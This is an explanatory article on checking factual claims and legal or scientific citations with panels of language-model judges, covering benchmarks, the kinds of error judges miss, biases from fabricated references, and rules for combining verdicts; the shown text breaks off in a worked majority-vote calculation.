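# Using several language-model judges to check factual claims and citations

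## What does it mean for language models to judge a claim or a citation?

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes replies to instructions. The reply can be an essay, a piece of code or a grade. For example, a user can give the model a sentence and its footnote and ask whether the source supports the sentence, and the model will return a verdict. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. When a program combines two or more judges' verdicts on the same item into a single verdict, the judges form a panel.

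People turned to language-model judges because there is far more text than people can check. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) observe in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that each test collection they used had taken considerable expert labor to cover a few thousand model outputs, which a working system can produce in seconds. Academic peer review already had a similar problem. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026) note in *RefVerifier* that reviewers on a deadline rarely check whether the cited papers support the text. They cite Greenberg's study of how an unsubstantiated claim about muscle damage spread through a network of 242 papers and gained authority from repetition alone.

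### What a judge receives and returns

A judge receives an instruction, called a prompt, along with the item to check and, in some designs, material to check it against. A typical prompt, from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), contains a question, the answer under review and a short reference answer. The judge must compare the two answers, ignore differences such as date formats and missing middle names, and reply with exactly "True" or "False" so that software can read and count the replies.

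In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had their judge write a short explanation and then either pick the better of two answers or score one answer from 1 to 10. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) includes a citation-checking prompt that gives the judge a claim, a web address and the content of the page, and allows a score of 1 if the page supports the facts or 0 if it does not. A 0 can mean either that the page contradicts the claim or that it never mentions it, and an editor would treat those two cases very differently. RefVerifier, the prototype that Mocan and colleagues built for peer reviewers, separates them by using four verdicts (supported, partially supported, not supported, not enough information) and adds an explanation. But a finer scale also creates more room for disagreement. On eight real manuscripts,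 the tool's verdicts matched a human annotator's 71% of the time, and in most of the mismatches the annotator had marked the claim as supported while the tool had marked it as only partially supported.

A bigger difference is whether the judge receives a source text. In reference-free judging, it receives only the claim and has to rely on what it learned in training. In grounded judging, it also receives a source text to check the claim against. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) isolates this difference by giving the same judges the same claims with and without a trusted reference.

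Kumar and colleagues give an example of an error that a judge could not have found from the reply alone. A user asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, which is understandable because the reply sounds careful and offers no guess. When the same judge also had the passages, it flagged the reply because the first passage gives a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot.

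A judge sometimes accepts a mistake that it has the knowledge to catch. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on ten mathematics questions, showing the candidate answers in both orders for 20 trials in total. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of them. The failures dropped to 6 when the prompt required it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a solution it had written earlier without seeing the candidate answers. The wrong answers in the prompt had been misleading GPT-4, since it improved without any outside information.

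A judge given a reference may not follow it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges in question answering often depart from the supplied reference when it conflicts with what the model learned in training, though the paper does not extend this finding to fact verification. Verga and colleagues suspected something similar of GPT-4. Its agreement with human graders rose when they told it to check whether the two answers matched and not to worry about real-world factuality.

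### Three questions about one sentence

*Reasoning across*, a lesson in an online course on AI for legal work, gives the example of a fluent, confident answer that puts a limitation period, the time within which a claimant has to sue, at three years. The answer cites an English case, *Harrington v Bellwether*, with a High Court reference number from 2019. The case does not exist, and the period is also wrong. Section 5 of the *Limitation Act 1980* allows six years for an action founded on simple contract, from the date the cause of action accrued.

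Three judges then evaluate the answer. The first rewards confident prose and passes it. The second checks citations and finds no record of the cited case. The third compares the answer with the statute and finds that it gives the wrong period. They reject the answer, two to one. If two judges had rewarded style and only one had checked sources, a majority vote would have passed it.

The lesson's author scripted all three verdicts, and no language model runs. The example illustrates why someone might want judges with different jobs, but it is not evidence that real models would divide the work so neatly.

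It does help to separate three questions that people often run together when they say that they have "checked" a citation:

- Is the claim true?
- Does the cited source exist?
- Does the source support the claim?

In the lesson's example, the answers to the first two questions are no, so the third doesn't arise. If the example gave the correct period of six years but still cited *Harrington v Bellwether*, its statement of law would be right for a simple contract, but the case would still be imaginary. If it kept the three years but cited a real contract case, a check that the case exists would find nothing wrong, even though the period would still be wrong.

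*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, makes the same distinction with a true statement: the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* for this is correct and properly supported. An answer that cites *Miranda v. Arizona* is also correct and cites a real case, but *Miranda* has nothing to do with marriage. A citation can also support a statement that is wrong. One tool, asked about abortion law, described a constitutional standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and linked to a real, later case that discusses it. The Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. A judge that compared the answer with the linked case might well have found support for a statement that was no longer good law.

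Magesh and colleagues consider errors of this sort potentially more dangerous than outright invention, because a reader has to open the source, understand it and weigh its authority to notice them. They also criticize a vendor's promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations, which is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every query would also meet that standard.

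Each question needs a different kind of check. Checking whether a cited work exists mostly means looking it up. RefVerifier splits a bibliography entry into fields such as author, title and year, compares these with scholarly databases, and marks the reference as validated, suspicious or impossible to validate. *CiteAnchor* (2026) describes a system that returns "Real" or "Fake" and uses a language model only for cases that fixed rules cannot settle. If a database record omits the year, the system treats the year in the citation as neither confirmed nor refuted.

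To check whether a source supports a claim, a judge has to read the cited text. A prompt in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) requires a model judging legal citations to confirm that any quoted words appear in the cited text and that the cited page, not just the case in general, supports the specific claim. Discussing the same area of law is not enough. Judges do have trouble with this distinction. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* scores relevance separately from factual support, and it found that sources on the right topic but with the wrong facts were the most frequent cause of disagreement about relevance.

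Whether a claim is true is the broadest of the three questions, since the evidence for or against it can be anywhere. Mocan and colleagues deliberately leave this question out. Their tool checks only whether the cited source supports the sentence, regardless of the rest of the literature. That limit is reasonable for peer review, but the tool can mark a false claim "supported" if the cited paper is wrong.

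### Counting the mistakes

A judge can err in two ways. It can pass a false or unsupported claim (a false accept), or flag a true and supported claim as wrong (a false reject). Suppose a judge reviews 100 cited claims, 90 supported by their sources and 10 not, with the following made-up results.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 90 supported claims | 81 | 9 false rejects |
| 10 unsupported claims | 6 false accepts | 4 |

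The judge is right about 85% of the 100 claims, but it accepted 6 of the 10 unsupported claims it was meant to catch. Its accuracy is still high because most claims in the sample are supported. A judge that accepted every claim would be right 90% of the time.

Balanced accuracy corrects for the imbalance. It is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected:

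(81/90 + 4/10) / 2 = (0.90 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.65

The judge that accepts everything gets (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. The measure still gives both kinds of error equal weight, which may not suit the person who signs the document. Zhou and Lin treat the false accept as the safety-critical error, since a rejection at least blocks the claim. Confusingly, they call it a "false negative", because in their experiments a positive result means the judge has detected a corrupted claim.

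Kumar and colleagues used this measure to test how much a source document helps a judge. They gave 1,100 human-labeled claims to three judges whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17. Balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, not far above guessing, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the document therefore beat the best judge without it by almost 0.19, while the choice of judge changed the score by about 0.02 in either condition.

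### From one judge to a panel

Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of language models as judges in June 2023. They compared GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students, on 80 questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. The result did much to win acceptance for the method. However, predicting which answer people prefer is a different task from checking whether a citation supports a claim.

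The same study also found problems with relying on a single judge. GPT-4 compared pairs of very similar answers in both orders and gave a consistent verdict in only 65% of cases. Two other models preferred an answer padded with a reworded copy of its own list about nine times in ten. An obvious remedy for such biases is to use other judges as well.

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used several copies of one model as judges. Each copy received a different role description, the copies discussed the answers, and the system then took a vote. On 80 questions, agreement with human annotators rose from 53.8% to 60.0% for ChatGPT and from 61.3% to 63.8% for GPT-4, a gain of only two questions for GPT-4. When every copy of ChatGPT had the same role description, the discussion brought no real improvement over a single judge.

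In April 2024 Verga and colleagues replaced GPT-4 as the judge with a panel of three smaller models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5), at less than a seventh of the cost. They measured how well each judge agreed with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches due to chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The panel agreed with the human graders more closely than GPT-4 did on all three sets of single-step questions. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the panel scored 0.763 and GPT-4 scored 0.627.

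The panel's margin over GPT-4 depended partly on the wording of the prompt. A prompt tuned for GPT-4 raised GPT-4's score to 0.725 and lowered the panel's to 0.699, although the panel with its original prompt still did best. The panel did only slightly better than its own best member on two question sets, by 0.014 and 0.004. On the third, HotpotQA, Haiku alone scored 0.873 and the panel scored 0.867. These results gave someone choosing between GPT-4 and the panel good reason to choose the panel, but much less reason if they already knew that Haiku was good at this task.

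Panel members can differ by model, by instructions, or by the evidence and tools available to them. Verga's panel uses different models in the hope that different training leaves different gaps in their knowledge. ChatEval gives one model several sets of instructions, which changes its focus but not the gaps in its knowledge. A specialist judge, told to check only one thing, may be no more than the same model with different instructions. Evidence and tools change what a judge can find out. The citation checker in the limitation example needs a case database to search. Without one, a model told to look for *Harrington v Bellwether* can only report whether the name seems familiar, which is reference-free judging.

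Panels of language-model judges have become popular since 2024. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) describes them as a practical alternative to a single judge, but proves that one corrupted judge can shift a simple average arbitrarily far. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a more awkward problem that arises even without a corrupted judge. Nine judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent votes, because they tended to be wrong on the same items, and the best single judge roughly matched or beat the whole panel. Two judges may therefore accept a claim because it is true or because they share a mistake, and their verdicts alone don't show which.

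## Which false claims does a single judge accept?

How much a second judge can add depends on which false claims the first one accepts. A current model given the source text rejects nearly every claim that the text contradicts. It accepts more of the claims that the text doesn't address, particularly when they sound right. Invented references can also lead a judge to a wrong answer, although the studies disagree about how often.

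### Seven kinds of error

A database search reveals the errors at the top of this table. The checker has to read the source to find those further down, and has to read other material as well to find the last one.

| Error | What the checker must look up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | A database of cases or publications | *Harrington v Bellwether*, the invented contract case |
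| The name and the reference belong to different sources | Whether both lead to the same record | "*Miranda v. Arizona*, 347 U.S. 483", which is the reference for *Brown v. Board of Education* |
| The page is wrong | The cited page | A claim about notice cites a page of the right case that discusses remedies |
| The quotation differs from the original | The exact words in the source | The source has "a valid line of reasoning" and the brief quotes "no valid line of reasoning" |
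| The source contradicts the claim | The passage that deals with the point | The claim calls a Taylor series a finite sum and the cited textbook defines it as an infinite one |
| The source is silent on the claim | The whole source | The claim gives the length of a prison sentence that appears nowhere in the opinion |
| The rule is wrong or outdated, although the quotation is correct | Later cases, statutes or research | An accurate quotation from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, presented as current law |

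The notice example comes from *Is this Citation on Point?* and the Taylor series example from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* One citation can contain several of these errors. The categories in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark of altered legal briefs, also allow for this.

Even the first lookup requires judgment, because a missing record does not prove that the work doesn't exist. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated checker over 2.2 million citations in computer science papers. It flagged 2,530 for which it found no close title match. The researchers checked these by hand for about a month and found that 1,301 were valid, 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. They went through a conference's complete proceedings to establish that one supposed paper did not exist. In *Are Fake Citations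 a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the automated lookup agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because it could not distinguish a nonexistent work from one outside its databases.

In the same study, a citation to a real work counts as real even if the year or venue is wrong. A citation that pairs a real title with another work's authors counts as fabricated, since no work matches that combination.

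Researchers usually study citation errors by planting them. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) alters the one citation in a short legal paragraph so that it still looks plausible. *Is this Citation on Point?* plants errors at three levels of difficulty. The easiest errors replace the cited case with an unrelated one. The middle level substitutes another case from the same document, which may well concern the same topic. The hardest errors change only the page number, so the case is real and relevant, and the checker has to read the cited page to discover that that page does not support the point.

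Citation errors that can be found only by reading the source seem to be far more common than invented sources. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), which sorts misrepresentations of scientific sources into nine types, cites an estimate from manual checking that 25.4% of citations misreport their source in some way and 11.9% do so seriously. The 739 invalid citations in *GhostCite* are about one in 3,000. The samples and methods differ, and *GhostCite* looked only for titles that did not match. Still, the gap is so large that a tool that only confirms that sources exist probably misses most citation errors.

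### PARCEL, a test with the whole opinion supplied

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tests judges that have the real source and must decide whether it supports the claim. Its benchmark, PARCEL, consists of explanatory parentheticals, the short notes lawyers put in brackets after a citation to state what the case shows. A typical one begins with "holding that" or "reasoning that" and continues for a line or two.

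The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to extract more than 700 parentheticals from 85 briefs filed with the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. They discarded direct quotations and simple factual summaries and kept 180 as samples of the style. A model given these samples in its prompt wrote up to ten supported claims about each of 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025, 849 in total. The model then turned the supported claims into false ones. It had access to the full opinion for this step, so the false claims stay on topic and use the court's vocabulary.

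Half of the 3,396 claims in the finished set are refuted, meaning they conflict with the opinion. A quarter are supported, and the remaining quarter are not-found claims, which the opinion neither supports nor contradicts. Demir and Canbaz used four methods to produce the refuted claims and three to produce the not-found claims. The last column gives the average accuracy of the seven models they tested.

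| Label | Method | Change to the claim | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Scope contradiction | Alters a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | 0.97 |
| Refuted | Logic reversal | Reverses the outcome, such as "affirmed" to "reversed" | 0.96 |
| Refuted | Entity swap | Replaces a name or statute with another from the same opinion | 0.91 |
| Refuted | Authority swap | Attributes the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse | 0.86 |
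| Not found | Missing detail | Adds a plausible fact, such as a filing date | 0.81 |
| Not found | Unaddressed argument | Has the court decline to decide a point that never came up | 0.80 |
| Not found | Phantom citation | Adds a relevant precedent that the opinion does not cite | 0.72 |

Each model received the whole opinion, one claim and a brief instruction to answer Supported, Refuted or Not Found, with no worked examples. The main safety measure is the false entailment rate, the share of refuted and not-found claims that the model labels Supported:

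FER = P(ŷ = 1 | y ∈ {−1, 0})

Here y is the correct label and ŷ is the model's answer, with 1 for Supported, −1 for Refuted and 0 for Not Found. The false entailment rate is the rate of false accepts. Confusing Refuted with Not Found lowers a model's accuracy but doesn't change its false entailment rate, because either answer keeps the claim from being accepted.

| Model | Not-found claims accepted | Refuted claims accepted | All false claims accepted |
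|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.67% | 3.37% | 3.47% |
| GLM-4.7 | 9.55% | 1.18% | 3.97% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 8.25% | 2.41% | 4.36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.60% | 2.95% | 6.17% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13.43% | 6.73% | 8.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.66% | 9.14% | 9.98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.76% | 4.42% | 19.21% |

Together, the seven models accepted 15.4% of the not-found claims and 4.3% of the refuted ones. Much of that difference comes from Llama. Without it, the rate for not-found claims falls to 9.9%, while the rate for refuted claims stays at 4.3%. Most of the models still accept not-found claims more often, but the ratio is closer to two than four, and Gemini 3 Flash shows almost no difference. Gemini's lead warrants some caution because the model also extracted the sample parentheticals and apparently wrote the claims. None of the seven is among the strongest models of late 2026, so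 the pattern is more informative than the exact rates.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of claims. PARCEL contains twice as many refuted claims as not-found ones, which lowers the rate for a model that is good at spotting contradictions. With equal numbers of each, Llama's rate would be 26.6% instead of 19.21%. Ordinary accuracy is an even poorer guide to how often a model accepts false claims. Llama judged 81% of all claims correctly although it accepted almost half of the not-found ones, and Kimi was slightly more accurate than GLM but accepted more false claims.

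Phantom citations were the hardest type on average. Llama got only 24% of them right, and the other six models got between 73% and 95%. Yet they seem to be among the easiest errors to catch without a language model, since a program could check whether the opinion contains the precedent's name. That search wouldn't catch an authority swap, because the holding does appear in the opinion and the checker has to know whether the passage belongs to the majority or to a dissenting judge. GLM got authority swaps right 98% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b got them right 77% of the time.

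### A claim that is right in law but absent from the opinion

Demir and Canbaz read the 27 claims that at least six of the seven models got wrong. One claim describes a case as an appeal from a conviction for leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The opinion, which gives very few facts, affirms the order below and finds that a rational jury could have concluded that the defendant violated Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a). It does not mention leaving the scene or a personal injury.

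That section of the statute covers leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt, so the description is legally accurate. The models evidently relied on this fact when they answered Supported. The correct label is Not Found, because the task was to judge the claim against the opinion alone. Demir and Canbaz call this error knowledge leakage, meaning that the model used what it learned in training instead of the text it was told to use.

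A practicing lawyer might agree with the models here, because the opinion identifies the offense by number and anyone can look it up. Some of PARCEL's false accepts may therefore be claims that a careful human reviewer would pass. Demir and Canbaz call the pattern recurring but do not count such cases. The models, however, did not look the number up. If a model recalled the section incorrectly, or the legislature had since amended it, the same shortcut would pass a false claim and the verdict would look the same. Supplying the text of the statute along with the opinion would let a judge accept the claim for a reason that someone could check.

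Judges that depart from a supplied text still seem to understand the task. When *Judging Against the Reference* replaced the correct reference answer with the answer the judge would give on its own, judges followed the replacement almost as accurately as the original.

### Why silence is harder to detect than contradiction

A judge can recognize a contradiction by finding one passage that conflicts with the claim. When the source doesn't address the claim, the judge has to search the whole text, find nothing, and conclude that the claim isn't covered. A well-made not-found claim also shares its parties, statutes and vocabulary with the source, so the judge finds many passages that nearly match.

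Language models may have a more basic difficulty noticing what is missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. They also tested whether three models could find lines inserted into a document. The models found nearly all the insertions in poems, scoring about 99.5% on a measure that penalizes both misses and false reports. On omissions, their scores fell by 56.9% on average. The researchers suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one part of its input to another, because it matches against items that are present and a gap contains nothing to match. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers marked each missing line with a placeholder.

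This result may not apply directly to PARCEL, because a citation judge is given the claim and so knows what to look for, which the models in *AbsenceBench* did not. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compare the two situations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They took notes summarizing medical consultations and introduced one error into each, either by removing a fact that was in the consultation transcript or by adding or altering a statement. They then measured how often a judge with the transcript scored the flawed note below the clean version, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was between 0.50 and 0.63 for removed facts and between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered statements.

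A not-found claim resembles an added statement because both appear in the text under review but not in its source. Judges were fairly good at catching added statements, so difficulty noticing gaps can't fully explain PARCEL's results. Knowledge leakage probably explains part of the rest. Detection of removed facts improved only when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which meant checking whether specific facts were present instead of asking what was missing.

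Judges also tend to avoid the verdict "not enough evidence" even when it is available. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four recent models claims from a fact-checking collection, along with evidence that human annotators had selected. The evidence was insufficient for 35 of the claims, but each model still gave a definite verdict on 3 to 10 of them. The sample is small, and the counts combine "supports" with "refutes", so only some of these errors are false accepts.

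Xu also tested the models on 150 claims with substantial evidence on both sides, for which the correct verdict was "conflicting". The models chose one side in 21% to 48% of cases. Xu then asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra had wrongly chosen a side on 44 claims. On 29 of these, it now recognized the conflict and quoted a passage for each side, so it had given the wrong verdict even though it could read the evidence correctly. One possible cause, which Xu mentions but did not test, is that ordinary training and testing give models no more credit for admitting uncertainty than for answering wrongly, which encourages them to guess.

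In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), which used scientific claims, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 mostly made the opposite mistake, answering "Not Enough Evidence" when the evidence did settle the claim. A judge can also wrongly call a claim refuted because the evidence doesn't mention it. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) includes an explicit rule, with three worked examples, that such a claim is "insufficient" and never "refuted". Without the rule, a judge confuses the two. PARCEL's models also labeled 5.4% of not-found claims Refuted, but they labeled almost three times as many Supported.

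### Do judges lean toward acceptance?

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found a much stronger tendency to accept errors in a different task. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by students, then judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, some of which referred to code that the student had never written. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%.

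Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that passes 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones would still be right about 91% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, however, would be about 0.6.

PARCEL's judges accepted 97.8% of supported claims, a rate similar to that of Jain's judges, but they also caught the great majority of false ones. This may be partly because PARCEL's models were generally newer, but the tasks also differ. A PARCEL judge can look for the answer in the opinion, while a judge of programming feedback has to work out what a faulty program does and what the student meant it to do. Judges may default to approval when they cannot complete the check.

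*GhostCite*, by contrast, found that models rejected most valid references, so a general readiness to approve does not explain their errors. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4, web search and a list of 100 references, half of them valid, and asked which were valid. On average, the models accepted only 15 of the 50 valid references and caught 23 of the 50 invalid ones, for an accuracy of 38%, which is worse than guessing. The most accurate model, ERNIE, caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the valid ones. The invalid references came from published papers, where authors and reviewers had missed them, so they may have been unusually convincing, but that does not explain why the models rejected so many valid ones.

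### References and confident prose

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether invented references make a wrong answer more persuasive. They took questions about common misconceptions, each with a right and a wrong answer. They had a model add academic jargon and fabricated citations, such as a recent study by a Dr. Smith at MIT, to the wrong answer, and left the right answer plain. Three judges chose the better answer in 500 of these pairs. In a second test, the wrong answer used assertive wording and the right one used hedges such as "it is possible that".

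| Judge | Right choices when the wrong answer has fake references | Right choices when the wrong answer sounds more confident |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% |

Fake references misled judges far more than a confident tone did. Yin and colleagues report no results for the unaltered answers, so the exact size of the effect is unknown. However, both tests used the same collection of questions, so judges that chose correctly more than 90% of the time in one test presumably knew most of the answers in the other.

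A warning in the prompt about appeals to authority raised Claude's score to 90.6% and Gemma's to 74.8%. Asking the judge to review its own verdict for bias helped less. Of Claude's 106 original mistakes, the warning corrected 62 and the self-review corrected 28. A typical failed review identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still described the original verdict as unbiased.

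These judges compared two answers, only one of which had references. A citation checker normally sees one claim at a time, always with a reference. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested a situation closer to this, although their seven models responded to claims and were not formally acting as judges. Their 220,564 prompts combined true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. When the claim was false, a fabricated citation reduced errors in three models by roughly 7 to 14 percentage points, possibly because it prompted closer scrutiny. It increased errors in three others by up to about 5 points and made no clear difference to the seventh.

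The largest effect was on true claims, which every model was 3 to 22 points more likely to deny when a fabricated citation was attached. Real citations had a similar effect in six of the seven models. The journal's prestige made almost no difference. So when a judge can't access the source, a dubious reference may cause more false rejections than false acceptances. Yin's result is a better guide to how a judge chooses between a well-referenced false claim and a true claim without references.

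Other cues can have similar effects. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that, for questions about images, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted judges' verdicts about as much as a deliberate attempt at persuasion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) shows that access to evidence does not always help. Its judges could use tools to inspect the result of a task. In one case, two judges confirmed that all 200 rows of data had been transferred to a new database. One of them had also received a false note about the outcome, attributed to an expert, and it deferred to the note and marked the run as failed.

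A judge's written reasons are unlikely to reveal that a label on an answer influenced the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached labels to answers and found that judges favored answers labeled as recent. Judges also preferred answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary person, and ranked those attributed to a language model lowest. Their explanations rarely mentioned the labels.

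## How is a panel of checkers built, and how are its verdicts combined?

A program can find several kinds of citation error without a language model. It can look up a case, compare its name with a database record and search the opinion for a quotation. A confident tone does not affect these checks, so builders of citation checkers tend to run them first and keep the judges for questions of meaning. They then need a rule for combining the results. The same three verdicts can pass a false claim under one rule and block it under another, and a rule that works for three similar judges can fail badly with specialists.

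### One citation, step by step

*Is this Citation on Point?* reproduces an error from a real court filing. The filing cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, 217 F.R.D. 309, at page 322, for a quotation that does not appear in the opinion. The quotation included the words "The duty to supervise is nondelegable." The case exists, and the filing gave the correct volume (217), series of law reports (F.R.D.) and first page (309).

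A checker first has to find the citation in the text. In April 2024, Free Law Project, the US nonprofit that runs the CourtListener database of court opinions, announced a tool that finds and looks up case citations without a language model. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* (2024), the tool accepts about 50 pages of text at a time, finds the citations with a parser called Eyecite, and looks each one up among some 18 million.

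References in scientific papers are less regular, so their parsers fail more often. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a system that tries fixed rules first and uses a language model only if the rules cannot recover the main fields. Xu and colleagues use a model even later, after every database search has failed, in case a parsing mistake caused the failure.

The checker also needs the claim and any quotation attached to the citation, and a language model usually has to extract them. *Who Checks the Citations?* used a model for this when preparing its test briefs, and required every extract to match the original text exactly, so the model could not reword it.

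The next step is to look up the citation. Free Law Project's tool separates citations into those it found, those that look valid but have no record, and those that name an unknown series, such as "33 Umbrella 422". It also reports ambiguous citations, such as "1 H. 150", which could refer to reports from Ohio, Hawaii or New York. Two of these have a case at that volume and page. For *Zubulake*, the program would also compare the case name in the filing with the name in the record. The tool does not cover statutes or law journals, so a citation to an act of Congress must be checked against another source.

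For a paper without an identifier, the lookup must allow for small differences. A tool described in *HALLMARK* (2026) calculates a match score, again without a language model, by weighting title similarity at 70% and author-list similarity at 30%. A reference with a perfect title and entirely wrong authors can still score 0.7, so the tool then compares the authors, year, venue and identifier separately.

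Designs differ most in how they classify a citation when a database search doesn't find it. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) searched three databases for 69,557 citations written by language models, found 40,529, and classified the rest as hallucinated, including any real works missing from the databases. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) used a separate "unresolved" category for real papers with incomplete records and invented citations that partly resemble an existing work.

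The second approach is safer for a document that someone is about to file. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, the test briefs contained 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors. GPT-5 flagged 25%, confirmed 40 through other searches and left 33 undecided.

The checker then fetches the source. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a tool for scientific manuscripts that looks for each cited paper in 14 open-access collections. In its example of a typical paper, 30 of the 50 references have full text available. Before using a file, the tool compares its title, authors and year with the reference, since a wrong identifier can lead to the wrong paper. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, 19.9% of the legal opinions retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so nobody could use those copies to check page 322.

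An ordinary text search of the *Zubulake* opinion shows that the quotation is missing. The search has to allow for the conventions of quoting. One brief in *Who Checks the Citations?* quotes a sentence beginning "[T]he parties' dispute", where the brackets mark a changed capital letter, so a literal search would fail. But the search must still catch changes in wording. The benchmark's altered version of the same sentence replaces "falls within those carve-outs" with "resides within those exclusions". This is a misquotation, but a judge asked only about meaning could reasonably accept it because the meaning is the same.

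This is the first step that requires a judge to read anything. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, the judge receives the paragraph with the citation marked and the text of the cited page, or of the whole document if the citation gives no page. It answers yes or no and gives a reason. When the prompt also told judges to verify support on the cited page, the share of wrong-page citations they caught in court opinions rose by 10 to 28 percentage points, but they also rejected more good citations.

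Samsonau's tool shows the judge only the sections of the cited paper most similar to the claim, which cuts the number of model calls for a 50-reference manuscript from about 2,000 to 800. If the judge finds no support, the tool extracts specific sentences, confirms by text matching that they occur in the paper, and asks the judge again. However, a judge that has seen only selected sections can't tell whether the rest of the paper supports the claim.

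A separate judge can check whether the rule is correct and current. This requires more than the cited opinion. CourtListener does not record whether a case is still good law, so without another source the judge has to rely on memory. For scientific citations, Samsonau's tool does a partial version of this check without a judge, by comparing each cited paper with a list of about 60,000 retractions.

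| Step | Usual method | Is a language model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the citation | Parser | Only for irregular references |
| Pick out the claim and quotation | Model that copies exact words | Usually |
| Look up the source | Database search | No |
| Fetch the text | Download, then compare title and authors | No |
| Match the quotation | Text search | No |
| Check support | Judge with the source text | Yes |
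| Check the rule | Judge with current law | Yes, though a list can reveal retractions |
| Combine the results | Fixed rule | No |
| Settle doubtful cases | Person | No |

A designer can fix this order in a program or let a language model choose each step. Samsonau fixes it so that someone else can repeat and audit the check. *Who Checks the Citations?* let the models choose. In 39.7% of its runs, GPT-5 repeated a citation lookup, and in 29.5% it reached the limit of 30 steps. For the three types of error that the researchers examined closely, 36.7% of the misses happened because GPT-5 ran out of steps before checking the citation. A program that treats "no objection" as approval would pass those citations, so the program has to record unfinished checks as unfinished.

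### Majority and veto

Suppose that several judges answer the same question about a claim. Each accepts a false claim with probability *a* and rejects a supported claim with probability *r*, and their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. For an odd number of judges *n*, let *m* = (*n* + 1)/2 be the smallest majority, and let C(*n*, *k*) be the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*. Then:

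Majority, false accepts = Σ C(n, k) aᵏ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from m to n

Majority, false rejects = Σ C(n, k) rᵏ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from m to n

Veto, false accepts = aⁿ

Veto, false rejects = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With three judges, 20% false accepts and 10% false rejects, a majority accepts a false claim if exactly two judges accept it or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

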